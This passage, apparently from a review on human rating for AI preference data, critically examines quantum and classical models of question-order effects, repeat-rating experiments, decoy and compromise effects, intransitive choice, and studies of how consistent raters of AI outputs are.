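Whether raters are asked about harm or harmlessness may also matter. If they behaved like the election forecasters, their probability estimates for a reply being harmful and for it being harmless would add up to about 120%. A developer who asked only about harmlessness and subtracted the answer from 100% would get a harm estimate about 20 points lower than one who asked about harm directly.

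## Experiments on whether answering changes later answers

Split-ballot polls can't show whether answering one question changes a person's mind about another. A more direct test is to ask the same person question A, then B, then A again. If the two questions are incompatible, the projective model predicts that some people will answer A differently the second time.

### Why repeated answers are a problem

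The 2014 objection by Khrennikov and colleagues rests on three claims about opinion questions. The first is that people give the same answer when asked the same question twice in a row. The second is that they also do so when another question comes in between, which psychologists call response replicability. The third is that the order of two questions affects the answers. The projective model can account for the first claim together with either of the others, but not with both.

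This is because, after a yes to A, the belief vector lies in the "yes to A" subspace. If the person is certain to say yes to A again after answering B, then projecting onto either answer to B must leave the vector inside that subspace. If P is the projection for "yes to A" and R is the projection for "yes to B", this means RP = PRP. Reversing the order of the factors leaves PRP unchanged but turns RP into PR, so RP = PR and the order effect disappears. Unsharp questions don't avoid this result, because Khrennikov and colleagues prove that an unsharp question is certain to get the same answer when immediately repeated only if it is an ordinary projection.

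They said they had no data for the second claim. They thought it would be "amazing" if questions like the one about Clinton's honesty did not behave this way, but they allowed for exceptions. For example, someone who wants a chocolate bar may no longer want it after being asked about losing weight.

One reply is that people repeat their first answer because they remember it and don't want to contradict themselves. Khrennikov and colleagues accept that this may be true, but ask why memory should matter only where the quantum model fails. If ordinary psychology explains the repeated answers, it might also explain the order effects, and then the quantum model would be unnecessary. Jerome Busemeyer, who had helped develop the quantum model of question order, was one of the paper's four authors.

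Random utility models have a similar problem. They assume a fresh random draw for each choice, as does the usual derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula. If a rater has a 73% chance of preferring answer A on each draw, these models predict that two verdicts on the same pair will agree only 61% of the time, even if they are given seconds apart. Researchers who test such models therefore avoid immediate repeats and put other questions in between, so that people forget their earlier choice.

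### The A-B-A experiment

In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) report what they describe as the first direct test. They recruited 325 people online and used 12 pairs of issues that had produced order effects in earlier research. For one pair, participants rated their approval of Barack Obama's work as president, then their satisfaction with the country, then their approval of Obama again. Each set of ratings took less than a minute.

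Busemeyer and Wang wanted participants to make a new judgment the second time instead of recalling the first. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100, which makes an exact answer harder to remember. They also had to memorise a three-digit number alongside each of the first two questions. When repeating the question, the researchers reminded participants that they had just thought about the country and asked what they thought "AT THIS MOMENT".

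Most participants' ratings changed somewhat. Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of each participant's rating change across the 12 sets. These standard deviations averaged about 10 points, with a quarter of participants below 3.5 and another quarter above 15.

These are mostly changes of degree, as their model predicts. Even when issues A and B differ most, the 99-dimensional model gives only a 10% chance that a person's second rating of A falls on the other side of the midpoint from the first, far below the 50% in the two-dimensional Clinton and Gore example. It therefore predicts that most people would repeat their answers in a yes/no version of the experiment, much as its critics expect.

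The model also predicts that the two ratings of A will agree less when A and B are less closely related. Across the 12 pairs, the two ratings of A did tend to correlate less strongly when A and B correlated less strongly (r = .86). Busemeyer and Wang concluded that the results support the quantum model.

But ordinary measurement error can produce the same pattern. Suppose people's true opinions on A and B correlate at .8, and each rating adds some random error. If the error is small enough that two ratings of the same issue correlate at .9, ratings of A and B will correlate at .72. If larger error lowers the first correlation to .7, the second will fall to .56. So if people rate some issues less precisely than others, both correlations will be lower for those issues, even if answering never changes an opinion.

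In 10 of the 12 pairs, ratings of B correlated more strongly with the second rating of A than with the first, which is harder to explain as random error. This suggests that people moved their opinion of A towards what they had just said about B, although the repeated question was worded almost as an invitation to do so.

An experimenter could distinguish the quantum model from measurement error by asking about A twice with nothing in between. The quantum model predicts perfect agreement between the two answers, while measurement error would produce some disagreement. Busemeyer and Wang left this condition out because the two questions would be closer together in time and people would find it easier to recall their first answer. Those are good reasons, but the omission leaves the model's most distinctive prediction untested. Few people could set a 101-point slider to exactly the same place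 twice, so a realistic quantum model would need to include some measurement error as well.

The number task doesn't seem to have overloaded participants' memory, since they recalled nearly all the numbers. Busemeyer and Wang acknowledge that people may have remembered their ratings too. The experiment shows that people will adjust a rating when asked to reconsider it, but how often they change a plain yes or no without being prompted is still unclear. *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I* (2016) said response replicability still lacked clear experimental confirmation. In *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgement and decision* (2025), Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues call the 2017 results controversial because of the instructions. They also report "very scant evidence" that everyone repeats an answer even when the same question comes twice in a row.

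### Models that allow for repeated answers

Ozawa and Khrennikov showed in 2019 that quantum instruments, which separate the probability of an answer from its effect on the person's state, can produce order effects even when people always repeat their earlier answer to a question. Their first example, in which everyone who answers one question then gives the opposite answer to the other, only proved that this is possible.

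A later version is more realistic. Everyone starts with a definite opinion on both questions and belongs to one of three types. One type never changes its opinions. For the second type, answering one question makes the opinion on the other disagree with that answer, and for the third type it makes the two agree. For example:

| Type and starting opinions | Clinton, Gore, Clinton | Gore, Clinton, Gore |
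| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed: both honest | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| Contrasting: both honest | yes, no, yes | yes, no, yes |
| Matching: only Clinton honest | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no |

The first and third answers always match, because by the third question the person's two opinions are already related as their type requires. The QQ equality also holds, because contrasting people always give two different answers and matching people never do, whichever question comes first. Tull and Ozawa report that a suitable mix of the types fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75%.

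They also point out that this model is equivalent to a deterministic classical one. Nobody in it is undecided, and the two questions are compatible. It resembles the classical crowds that can reproduce the poll results without quantum probability.

Busemeyer and colleagues describe two models that still treat the questions as incompatible but add a memory of earlier answers. In the first, some people reconsider a repeated question while others copy their earlier answer. If everyone in the two-dimensional Clinton and Gore example reconsidered, 50% would change their answer about Clinton. If 80% copied, 10% would change. In the second model, anyone who has already answered a question repeats the answer, even if their belief has since changed.

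Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi take a different approach, with a more general probability model outside standard quantum theory that also allows both effects.

### What the extra flexibility costs

In the two memory models, memory matters only when a question is repeated, so the first two answers still follow the projective rules and satisfy the QQ equality. But the models lose the projective model's prediction about the third answer. The first model has an adjustable share of copiers, so it can fit any rate of changed answers from zero up to the rate the projective model would give. To test it, researchers would need a separate measure of who is copying, such as asking people afterwards whether they remembered their first answer.

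The three-type model can match any two-question poll in which q is zero, so its only testable prediction for two-question polls is the QQ equality. That prediction comes from its designers' choice to have each person follow the same rule whichever question comes first. The theory of instruments doesn't require this.

Classical models have the same weakness if they are general enough. Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical Markov model, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, can reproduce any data from questions asked in sequence, as long as later questions don't affect earlier answers. For two yes/no questions, three states are enough: no answer yet, last answer yes, and last answer no. Because the modeller copies the observed percentages into the model, it fits the Rose and Jackson poll as well as the Clinton and Gore one, but it predicts nothing about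 the next poll.

A good fit alone can't show whether answering changes beliefs in a quantum or a classical way. Tull and Ozawa suggest either limiting both quantum and classical models to simpler ones or looking for data on joint decisions that no classical model of a specified form could produce. The first option restores the projective model's sharp predictions, but also its problem with repeated answers.

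### Quantum and Markov models of a rating scale

Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*, compared two restricted models with the same number of parameters. They asked 131 students to watch 12 public service announcements and, after each one, to rate from 1 to 9 how effective it was for themselves and for their friends. The order of the two questions varied at random.

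Students rated the announcements as more effective for themselves than for their friends. The gap was 0.50 points when they rated themselves first and 0.23 points when they rated their friends first, a statistically significant difference.

Both models treat a rating as a walk along 99 steps that starts near the middle. In the Markov model, the person is always at one definite step, and the second rating continues from wherever the first one ended. In the quantum model, the person's state is spread over many steps, and the two questions use different axes. Wang and Busemeyer fitted both models to the full tables of paired ratings, using five parameters each:

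| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) |
| --- | --- |
| Quantum, both orders together | .90 |
| Markov, both orders together | .54 |
| Markov, each order fitted separately | .92 |

The quantum model clearly fits better when one set of parameters has to cover both orders, but it explains very little of the order effect the experiment was about. It predicts a gap between self and friends of 0.11 points when self comes first and 0.08 when friends come first, a difference of 0.03. The actual difference was 0.27. The high R² mostly reflects the general shape of the tables, such as the tendency to give both questions similar ratings. Both models also failed a test of whether their remaining errors could be due to chance.

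Wang and Busemeyer think the quantum model did better because it returns to a neutral viewpoint before moving to the second question, while the Markov model goes directly to the second question. They suggest that a Markov model with a partial return to the starting point, which would need one more parameter, might fit better, but they did not fit one. Until someone does, the result is stronger evidence against this particular Markov model than for quantum probability.

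### Judging midway through the evidence

Researchers can test more cleanly whether answering changes later answers by giving everyone the same information and asking only some of them for a judgment along the way. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) did this in Poland with 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training.

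Participants read summaries of six real criminal cases. Half of each summary pointed to guilt and the other half to innocence, in varying order. For three cases, participants rated the suspect's guilt after the first half and again at the end. For the other three, they gave only a final rating.

Wojciechowski and colleagues expected a midway rating of the suspect's guilt to push the final rating further in the direction of the second half, and it did (p = .004). Compared with people who had read the first half without rating guilt, those who had given a midway rating ended up rating guilt lower when the second half pointed to innocence and higher when it pointed to guilt.

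In the quantum account, a midway answer moves the belief vector onto the "guilty" or "innocent" ray, and the remaining evidence then rotates it. Suppose "innocent" is at 0 degrees, "guilty" is at 90, and the first half of the evidence leaves the vector at 100. The second half rotates it back 60 degrees. Without a midway question, the vector ends at 40 degrees, which gives a 59% chance of judging the suspect innocent. With a midway question, the answer is usually "guilty", which moves the vector to 90 degrees, and the second half then brings it to 30. Averaged over both possible midway answers, the chance of a final "innocent" judgment rises to 73%.

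The direction of this effect depends on the vector's angle before the question. If the first half had left it at 80 degrees instead of 100, the chance of an innocent judgment would have been 88% without the midway question and 73% with it. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe their diagram of the process as a caricature and say a full model needs many more details.

Other explanations predict the same result. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn had already concluded in a 1992 review that people who judge step by step give more weight to the latest evidence. Someone who has written down a high guilt rating may also want to show that they took the new evidence into account. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that a midway judgment affects the final one than that quantum rules explain the effect.

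It also found a plain order effect. Final ratings leaned towards whichever half came last, by 8 points out of 100 for attorneys, 14 for judges and 21 for lay people. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that legal training reduces the effect. Participants worked through the cases at home, where nobody could check that they read the halves in the right order, but both effects appeared again in a supervised session with psychology students.

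AI developers sometimes face a similar choice between having raters score reply A before reading reply B and having them read both before judging either. If the legal results carry over, scoring A first could exaggerate the contrast with B and give more weight to whichever reply came last. This prediction is inferred from criminal cases rather than measured on raters of AI outputs.

### Repeated items in rating work

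A developer might test a rater's reliability by showing them the same pair of AI answers twice. If the repeat comes straight away, the result may mostly measure memory. A rater who has a 73% chance of preferring answer A, and judges the pair afresh each time, gives the same verdict twice 61% of the time. If that rater remembers and copies the first verdict on 60% of repeats, agreement rises to 84%, although the underlying preference is no firmer.

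Waiting longer reduces copying but gives the rater's judgment more time to change. The rater may have read hundreds of other replies, received new guidelines or become stricter. Suppose there is no copying after a week, but the work in between has lowered the rater's chance of preferring A from 73% to 50%. Agreement then falls to 50%. The drop from 84% to 61% comes from forgetting the first answer and the drop from 61% to 50% comes from a changed preference, but the developer sees only the combined result.

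People may remember what they judged even after a long delay. Wojciechowski and colleagues showed the students the same cases again after three weeks, with names and other small details changed, and many students still recognised them. The order effect appeared again the second time, but the effect of the midway judgment did not. People may recognise long or unusual AI answers just as easily, but probably not short, similar ones.

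A developer could separate these influences better by keeping the delay the same and varying what raters do in between. If one group judges the politeness of other replies and another group checks their facts, any reliable difference in how they then judge the repeated pair must come from the intervening work. Asking raters afterwards whether they recognised the pair would help show how much of the agreement came from memory.

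## Experiments in which other options change a choice

A rater's preference between two replies may depend on which other replies are shown. InstructGPT's training relied on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that the odds of choosing one option over another don't change when other options are added or removed. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found several ways in which people's choices break this rule.

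### Similar options split the vote

The economist Gérard Debreu described the similarity effect in 1960 with a thought experiment, retold in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006). A music lover usually prefers a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony to one of a Debussy quartet. The shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra with a different conductor. The two Beethoven recordings now split the Beethoven choices, so Debussy may become the most likely choice. For example, the chances might change from 60% for Beethoven and 40% for Debussy to 30% for each Beethoven recording and 40% for Debussy.

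In 1972 Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a mechanism in which a person considers one feature at a time, picked at random, and drops every option that lacks it. Suppose a commuter is choosing between a car and a blue bus. Half the time she thinks of convenience first and chooses the car, and the other half she thinks of the environment first and chooses the bus. If a red bus is added, the car keeps its 50% and each bus gets 25%. The standard extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to three options would instead give each option a third.

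A crowd with stable tastes produces the same shares if half always want the car and the rest don't care about the colour of their bus. The similarity effect therefore doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are unstable. It is mostly a problem for developers who ask raters to pick the best reply from a set that contains near copies. Full rankings are less affected, because people who prefer Beethoven will put both recordings above Debussy, and comparing Debussy with either recording still gives the original 60 to 40 split.

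### Decoys and compromises

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers each. In one problem, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy, a third six-pack, cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. It was clearly worse than the first six-pack but not the second, which cost more.

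Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding them changed how people chose among the other options. Car A got 44% of choices against car B alone and 66% when the list included a decoy that was clearly worse than A. Across six kinds of product, adding a decoy raised the share of the option it was worse than, called the target, by an average of 9.2 points. This increase, known as the attraction effect, appeared in 18 of 24 comparisons. The effect was much weaker when the same students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. They chose the target 56% of the time with a decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier choices.

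A third option can also make another option more popular by making it look moderate. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this compromise effect on 372 students. In one problem, they chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. Some students also saw a 10-hour battery with no risk, and others saw a 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, but neither was available to buy. The 12-hour battery got 66% of choices when it was in the middle of the range and 40% when it was at the end. Across five kinds of product, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points.

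Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds in each row of this table to stay the same:

| Effect and pair of options | Shares in one set | Shares in the other set | Odds, first option to second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity: Beethoven and Debussy (invented shares) | 60% and 40% | 30% and 40%, with another Beethoven | 1.5 → 0.75 |
| Attraction: car A and car B | 44% and 56% | 66% and at most 34%, with a decoy | 0.8 → at least 1.9 |
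| Compromise: 12-hour and 14-hour batteries | 66% and 34%, beside a 10-hour one | 40% and 60%, beside a 16-hour one | 1.9 → 0.7 |

### Why decoys are harder to explain

Car A's share rises in the table, unlike Debussy's. The rise breaks a weaker rule called regularity, which says that adding an option never raises the share of an option already on the list.

Suppose everyone has a score for each car at the moment of choosing. Anyone who picks A out of three cars must score A above B, so they would also have picked A from the pair. A's share therefore can't be larger with the decoy than without it. This holds even if the scores differ between people, change from one moment to the next, or rise and fall together, as long as adding the decoy doesn't change the scores for A and B.

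If the rise from 44% to 66% is real, it rules out every random utility model whose scores don't depend on the other options, including Bradley-Terry and the more flexible models that economists built to handle the similarity effect. A mixed crowd could produce many of the poll results, but it can't explain this rise. The battery choices are just as hard for these models to explain, because both groups of students could only choose between the same two batteries.

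One defence is that people learn something from the extra option. A shopper who sees a 16-hour battery may conclude that 12 hours is short. Simonson tried to prevent this by printing the range of values on the market beside each attribute, and the effect still appeared.

### When decoys fail

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that decoys work mainly when products appear as rows of numbers. Across their 38 studies, a decoy significantly helped its target in four of the five that used only numbers and two of the five that added a picture or a description. In 27 others, people could taste, touch or see at least one of the relevant qualities, or read about it in words, and no decoy significantly helped its target.

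In one study, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. When the screen gave the chances as percentages, adding a decoy, a 28% chance of winning $30, raised the share who chose the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When it showed them as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. People could hardly have missed that the decoy was worse than the $33 gamble, because the two wheels were the same and the decoy's prize was smaller. Without the decoy, switching from percentages to wheels raised the share from 21% to 34%, nearly as much as the decoy did with percentages.

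Some decoys seemed to make people less likely to choose the option they resembled. Grape Kool-Aid fell from 53% of choices to 39% when the tasting included a watered-down grape drink, though this could be chance (p = .06). A mid-priced television fell from 53% to 35% when photographs showed the picture quality, but a study with about 4,000 people did not replicate that drop. The evidence for such reversals is weak, since only one of the 27 studies found a significant one.

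Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate five earlier experiments that had found the effect without describing the options purely in numbers. In one of the originals, 59 MBA students chose between magazine subscriptions. Adding a print-only subscription at the same price as print plus web raised the share choosing print plus web from 43% to 72%. In a repeat with 256 people, the share fell from 26% to 23%.

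*Antecedents of the Attraction Effect* (Mishra, Umesh and Stem, 1993) links the size of the effect to seven variables, including how well people know the product, how involved they are in the task, and how similar the decoy looks to the target. Simonson found that decoys worked better on students who expected to defend their choices in front of the class. He suggests that a clearly worse option gives people an easy reason to choose the one that beats it. The compromise effect was no stronger in those students, even though a middle option might seem equally easy to defend.

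### Choosing and pricing

People can reverse a preference when asked for it in a different way, even if the options stay the same. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. If each gamble had one fixed utility and both choosing and pricing measured it, the two answers would agree.

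Rieskamp and colleagues note that researchers still dispute why people's choices can conflict with their valuations, and don't agree on which is the better way to measure preferences. Many researchers prefer choices, as do most developers of reward models. A rater would show the same conflict by choosing reply A over reply B and then giving B the higher mark out of ten. A developer who mixed the two kinds of data would see a contradiction, although the rater might repeat both answers quite reliably.

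### Circular preferences and noise

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky showed that some choices go round in a circle. A simple rule can cause this. Suppose a rater goes by accuracy unless two replies are within five points of each other, and then goes by clarity:

| Reply | Accuracy | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 5 |
| B | 86 | 6 |
| C | 82 | 7 |

The rater prefers B to A and C to B, because the gaps in accuracy are too small to count and the preferred reply is clearer each time. But the rater prefers A to C, because A is eight points more accurate. According to the encyclopedia article *Tversky, Amos*, Tversky believed that people use shortcuts like this because they usually work well, though they also cause some predictable errors.

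Ordinary inconsistency can also make preferences look circular. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people reverse their choice on about a quarter of closely matched pairs of gambles when they see the same pair twice. If every choice carries the same independent risk of error, that risk is about 15%. About one in eight sets of three gambles would then produce circular choices, even for a person whose true preferences were transitive.

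Tversky therefore used a condition on repeated choices called weak stochastic transitivity. If someone chooses A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, they should also choose A over C more than half the time. Random slips pull these rates towards 50% but not past it, so slips alone can't produce a genuine violation. With few repeats, though, the measured rates can fall on the wrong side of 50% by chance.

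A group of raters with different rankings can violate the condition, and so can one person who wavers between several consistent rankings. A stricter test allows for this. A single ranking can include at most two of the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so in any mixture of rankings the rates for those three choices add up to at most 200%. Wavering could therefore produce a circle with rates of 65% at each step, which total 195%, but not one with rates of 80%, which total 240%.

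Birnbaum (2010) proposed testing whether people use the shortcut of deciding on one attribute at a time. If they do, two small improvements that can't reverse a choice separately shouldn't reverse it together. If the combination does reverse it, people must be weighing the attributes jointly, and any circular choices they make need another explanation.

Preferences can also break the Bradley-Terry formula without going in a circle. In a 1992 experiment that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, all three gambles were worth about the same on average:

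- Gamble A was a 29% chance of $3.
- Gamble B was a 5% chance of $17.50.
- Gamble C was a 9% chance of $9.70.

People chose A over B 59% of the time and B over C 72% of the time. From those figures, the formula predicts that they would choose A over C 79% of the time, but they did so 51% of the time. This is probably because B and C have similar chances of winning, so people compare their prizes, and B's looks much better. When options differ in both chance and prize, neither option stands out as clearly.

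If people prefer A to B and B to C, any model with one fixed score per option requires the preference for A over C to be at least as strong as each of those two preferences. Rieskamp and colleagues report that this requirement failed in about a quarter of sets of three options in two studies of gambles, and in 46% of sets when people chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. Some of these failures must be sampling error. That explanation is less likely for the gamble example, because the result was the same whether or not people played for real money.

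### The disjunction effect

The players in Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated most often when they didn't know their opponent's move. This is the disjunction effect, in which people choose differently when an outcome is unknown than they would under either known outcome. It violates the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would defect whatever the opponent did should also defect without knowing the move. Shafir and Tversky thought that players who didn't know the move failed to work through the two cases.

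Pothos and Busemeyer attribute the extra cooperation to interference between the two lines of thought. They calculate the size of the interference from the game's payoffs and people's tendency to keep their beliefs in line with their actions. If a player thinks the opponent's two moves are equally likely, the classical prediction is 9.5% cooperation, halfway between the 3% and 16% who cooperated after learning the opponent's move. Interference would have to add 27.5 percentage points to reach the actual 37%.

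The projection rules don't allow that much. Let p be the probability the player assigns to the opponent defecting, and suppose that learning the opponent's move only projects the belief vector. The two routes to cooperation have lengths √(.03p) and √(.16(1 − p)). Interference raises the probability of cooperation most when these lengths add directly. The probability is then the square of their sum, which is at most .03 + .16 = .19 for any p. Averaging over different players doesn't raise this limit.

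Interference alone therefore can't turn 3% and 16% into 37%. To fit those figures, a quantum model would have to assume that learning the opponent's move also changes the player in some other way. This limit is less of a problem for experiments in which more people cooperate after learning the move.

Pothos and Busemeyer report similar results for gambles that people can play a second time, including a 2020 study in which the order of presentation changed the size of the effect. They also point to experiments with faces. In one, which Busemeyer and Wang describe, participants decided whether to attack or withdraw from a person whose face suggested a "bad guy". They attacked 69% of the time when they made only that decision. When they first had to label the face, they attacked 63% of those they called bad and 41% of those they called good, or 59% overall.

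As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the 69% lies outside the 41–63% range, but here it is well within what interference allows. The effect seems to vary in size, though. In a similar 2016 experiment, labelling the face first lowered attacks on bad-looking faces by only 4 points and made no difference for good-looking ones.

In *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models*, Fisher, Houpt and colleagues built a classical model that fits the 2016 results about as well as a quantum one. In their model, people always label the face, silently if nobody asks them to, and sometimes revise the label before deciding whether to attack. If people who call a bad-looking face good revise that label less often when they have said it openly, the attack rate changes without violating classical probability.

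The classical model's weak point is its extra assumption, which Fisher and colleagues took from the pattern of the data. The model needs this assumption to produce the effect of labelling. With it, the model can produce the same 27 of 81 possible patterns of results as the standard quantum model. The classical model spreads its predictions more evenly over those 27, so a good fit is slightly weaker evidence for it than for the quantum model. Both models still need to be tested on new data that neither was built to fit.

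### Choices that build up over time

The main explanations for decoy and compromise effects are classical theories of how people compare options. Huber and colleagues suggest that people might compare options one attribute at a time and count the wins. In the beer problem, the $1.80 beer beats the $2.60 beer on price, loses to it on quality, and beats the decoy on quality, for two wins and one loss. The $2.60 beer has two wins and two losses. Without the decoy, each beer would have one win and one loss.

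No simple rule explains all three effects. Rieskamp and colleagues show that elimination by aspects explains the similarity effect but can't produce the compromise effect. A theory in which large disadvantages weigh more heavily than large advantages explains the compromise effect, because the middle option is never far behind on any attribute. But it doesn't explain why similar options take choices from each other.

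Other theories describe how a preference builds up over time. In 1985, Busemeyer tested choices between gambles and sure amounts. Both gambles paid zero on average, but results typically varied by about 5 cents for the mild one and 50 cents for the wild one. These are the shares of choices that went to the gamble:

| Sure alternative | Mild gamble | Wild gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lose 1 cent | 75% | 56% |
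| Gain 1 cent | 30% | 50% |

If each gamble had a fixed score, the one that did better against the sure loss would also do better against the sure gain. In the theory that Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, a person imagines one possible result after another, and their preference shifts a little each time until it is strong enough to act on. A difference of 1 cent has a clear effect when results vary by 5 cents but very little when they vary by 50, so choices about the more variable gamble stay close to even. The theory predicts the correct order in both rows without interference.

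Quantum models of how a preference develops over time predict that it will swing back and forth, while the usual classical models predict that it will grow steadily in one direction. Pothos and Busemeyer describe a 2020 experiment in which people repeatedly rated their preference between two restaurant coupons. The ratings swung as the quantum model predicted, and making an early choice changed the later ratings. But the coupons differed in quality, cost and distance, and Pothos and Busemeyer accept that classical models can also produce reversals when options differ in several ways. For example, a person whose attention moves from the food to the price and back could show similar swings.

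None of the models in Pothos and Busemeyer's review deals with decoys or compromises. Quantum rules allow one judgment to disturb another, but they don't explain why adding a worse beer should make people more likely to choose the beer that beats it. A quantum model would also need an account of how people compare the options, which the classical theories already have.

### Comparison sets for AI outputs

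Nobody seems to have tested for decoy or compromise effects in people who judge AI outputs. Recent studies have tested language models as the choosers. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) includes a decoy task for models. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical matter. These studies are a reason to check AI judges for similar effects, but they aren't evidence about human raters.

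If the consumer experiments are a guide, decoys should matter little when raters only read the replies, since people who read about a restaurant or tasted a drink weren't swayed by them. The risk is greater if the screen also shows numbers for each reply, such as accuracy and style scores from an automatic checker. A weak reply that matched a better one on accuracy but scored lower on style could then act as a decoy, much like Huber's cheap beer.

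Differences in reply length could produce the compromise effect. A 300-word reply is the middle option in a set with replies of 100 and 600 words, but the shortest in a set with replies of 600 and 900. If raters behave like Simonson's students, the 300-word reply would beat the 600-word one more often in the first set. A developer could check this by giving two random groups of raters the same pair of replies and changing only the third.

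## Studies of how consistent raters of AI outputs are

Most of the experiments so far tested voters, students or shoppers. A few studies of people who rate AI outputs or do similar labelling work have found a lot of inconsistency, but not all of it is an order effect. If rephrasing an item changes the answers, the cause is wording. If a rater gives the same item different scores on two occasions, with nothing deliberately changed in between, the result is instability, which could come from a slip, boredom or a real change of mind.

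### Near-repeats in two public datasets

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. The first, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 people to chat with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the person couldn't see. Each later turn offered two answers, both from the model the person had rated highest.

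In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). These scores are for the requests, not for an AI's replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, then compared the two scores that the same rater had given in each pair. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

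| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

A difference of 15 points is not large on a slider. When people in Busemeyer and Wang's A-B-A experiment rated the same political issue twice, less than a minute apart, the changes in their ratings had a standard deviation of about 10 points. If these changes follow a bell curve, 13% of the pairs of ratings will differ by at least 15 points.

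The PluriHarms figure also counts raters as inconsistent in many cases where they responded as intended. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent, but in the other four they thought one request was clearly worse, for instance because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. By their percentages, raters scored the worse request more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, so over two fifths of the 240 "inconsistencies" are distinctions that Ghafouri and colleagues wanted raters to make. Their stricter count of clear contradictions is 78 of 673, or 11.6%.

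PRISM has a similar problem because the software compared prompts, not answers. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the rater scored two different answers.

The two PRISM percentages, 19.9% and 56.4%, have different denominators. The first is a share of all pairs, so people with more pairs count for more, while the second weights every rater equally. The percentages probably also come from different sets of pairs. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues found 43,933 PRISM pairs. Of these, 54.9% were inconsistent, which is much closer to the median rater's 56.4%. The average difference of 23.7 points also fits the larger set. For the 683 pairs to reach that average, the inconsistent fifth would have to average about 59 points or more.

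The larger set of 43,933 pairs provides little evidence about consistency, because most of them are probably different answers to the same message, which raters are supposed to score differently. Four answers to one message make six pairs, so the opening messages of PRISM's 8,011 conversations could alone supply up to about 48,000 pairs.

### Identical items and the four categories

To find true repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. That left 44 cases, with scores 35 points apart on average. They sorted these into four categories:

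| Category | Meaning | Example and scores | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads or misuses the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
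| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from opinion research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and to fix the task when it is the cause. They also recommend improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and keeping genuine preferences as training data even when people disagree.

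The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, not of all ratings. They are 3.7% of the 683 pairs, but many of those pairs weren't repeats, so this isn't a good estimate of how common non-attitudes are either. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate a base rate, because they only classified items that had received inconsistent scores. Raters may have scored many more identical items consistently.

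The scores alone can't distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference, so Ghafouri and colleagues classified cases largely by whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classified as non-attitudes all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like, seven of the eight factual cases, and none of the other 18. They see this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but some of it results from their having used the type of content to assign the categories.

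Inattention could also produce many of the same scores. If a rater moved the slider carelessly, the score would look like a non-attitude when the reply was a greeting and like a measurement artifact when the reply was obviously broken. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. That makes general carelessness less likely, but a rater who passes a check can still rush when rating a greeting.

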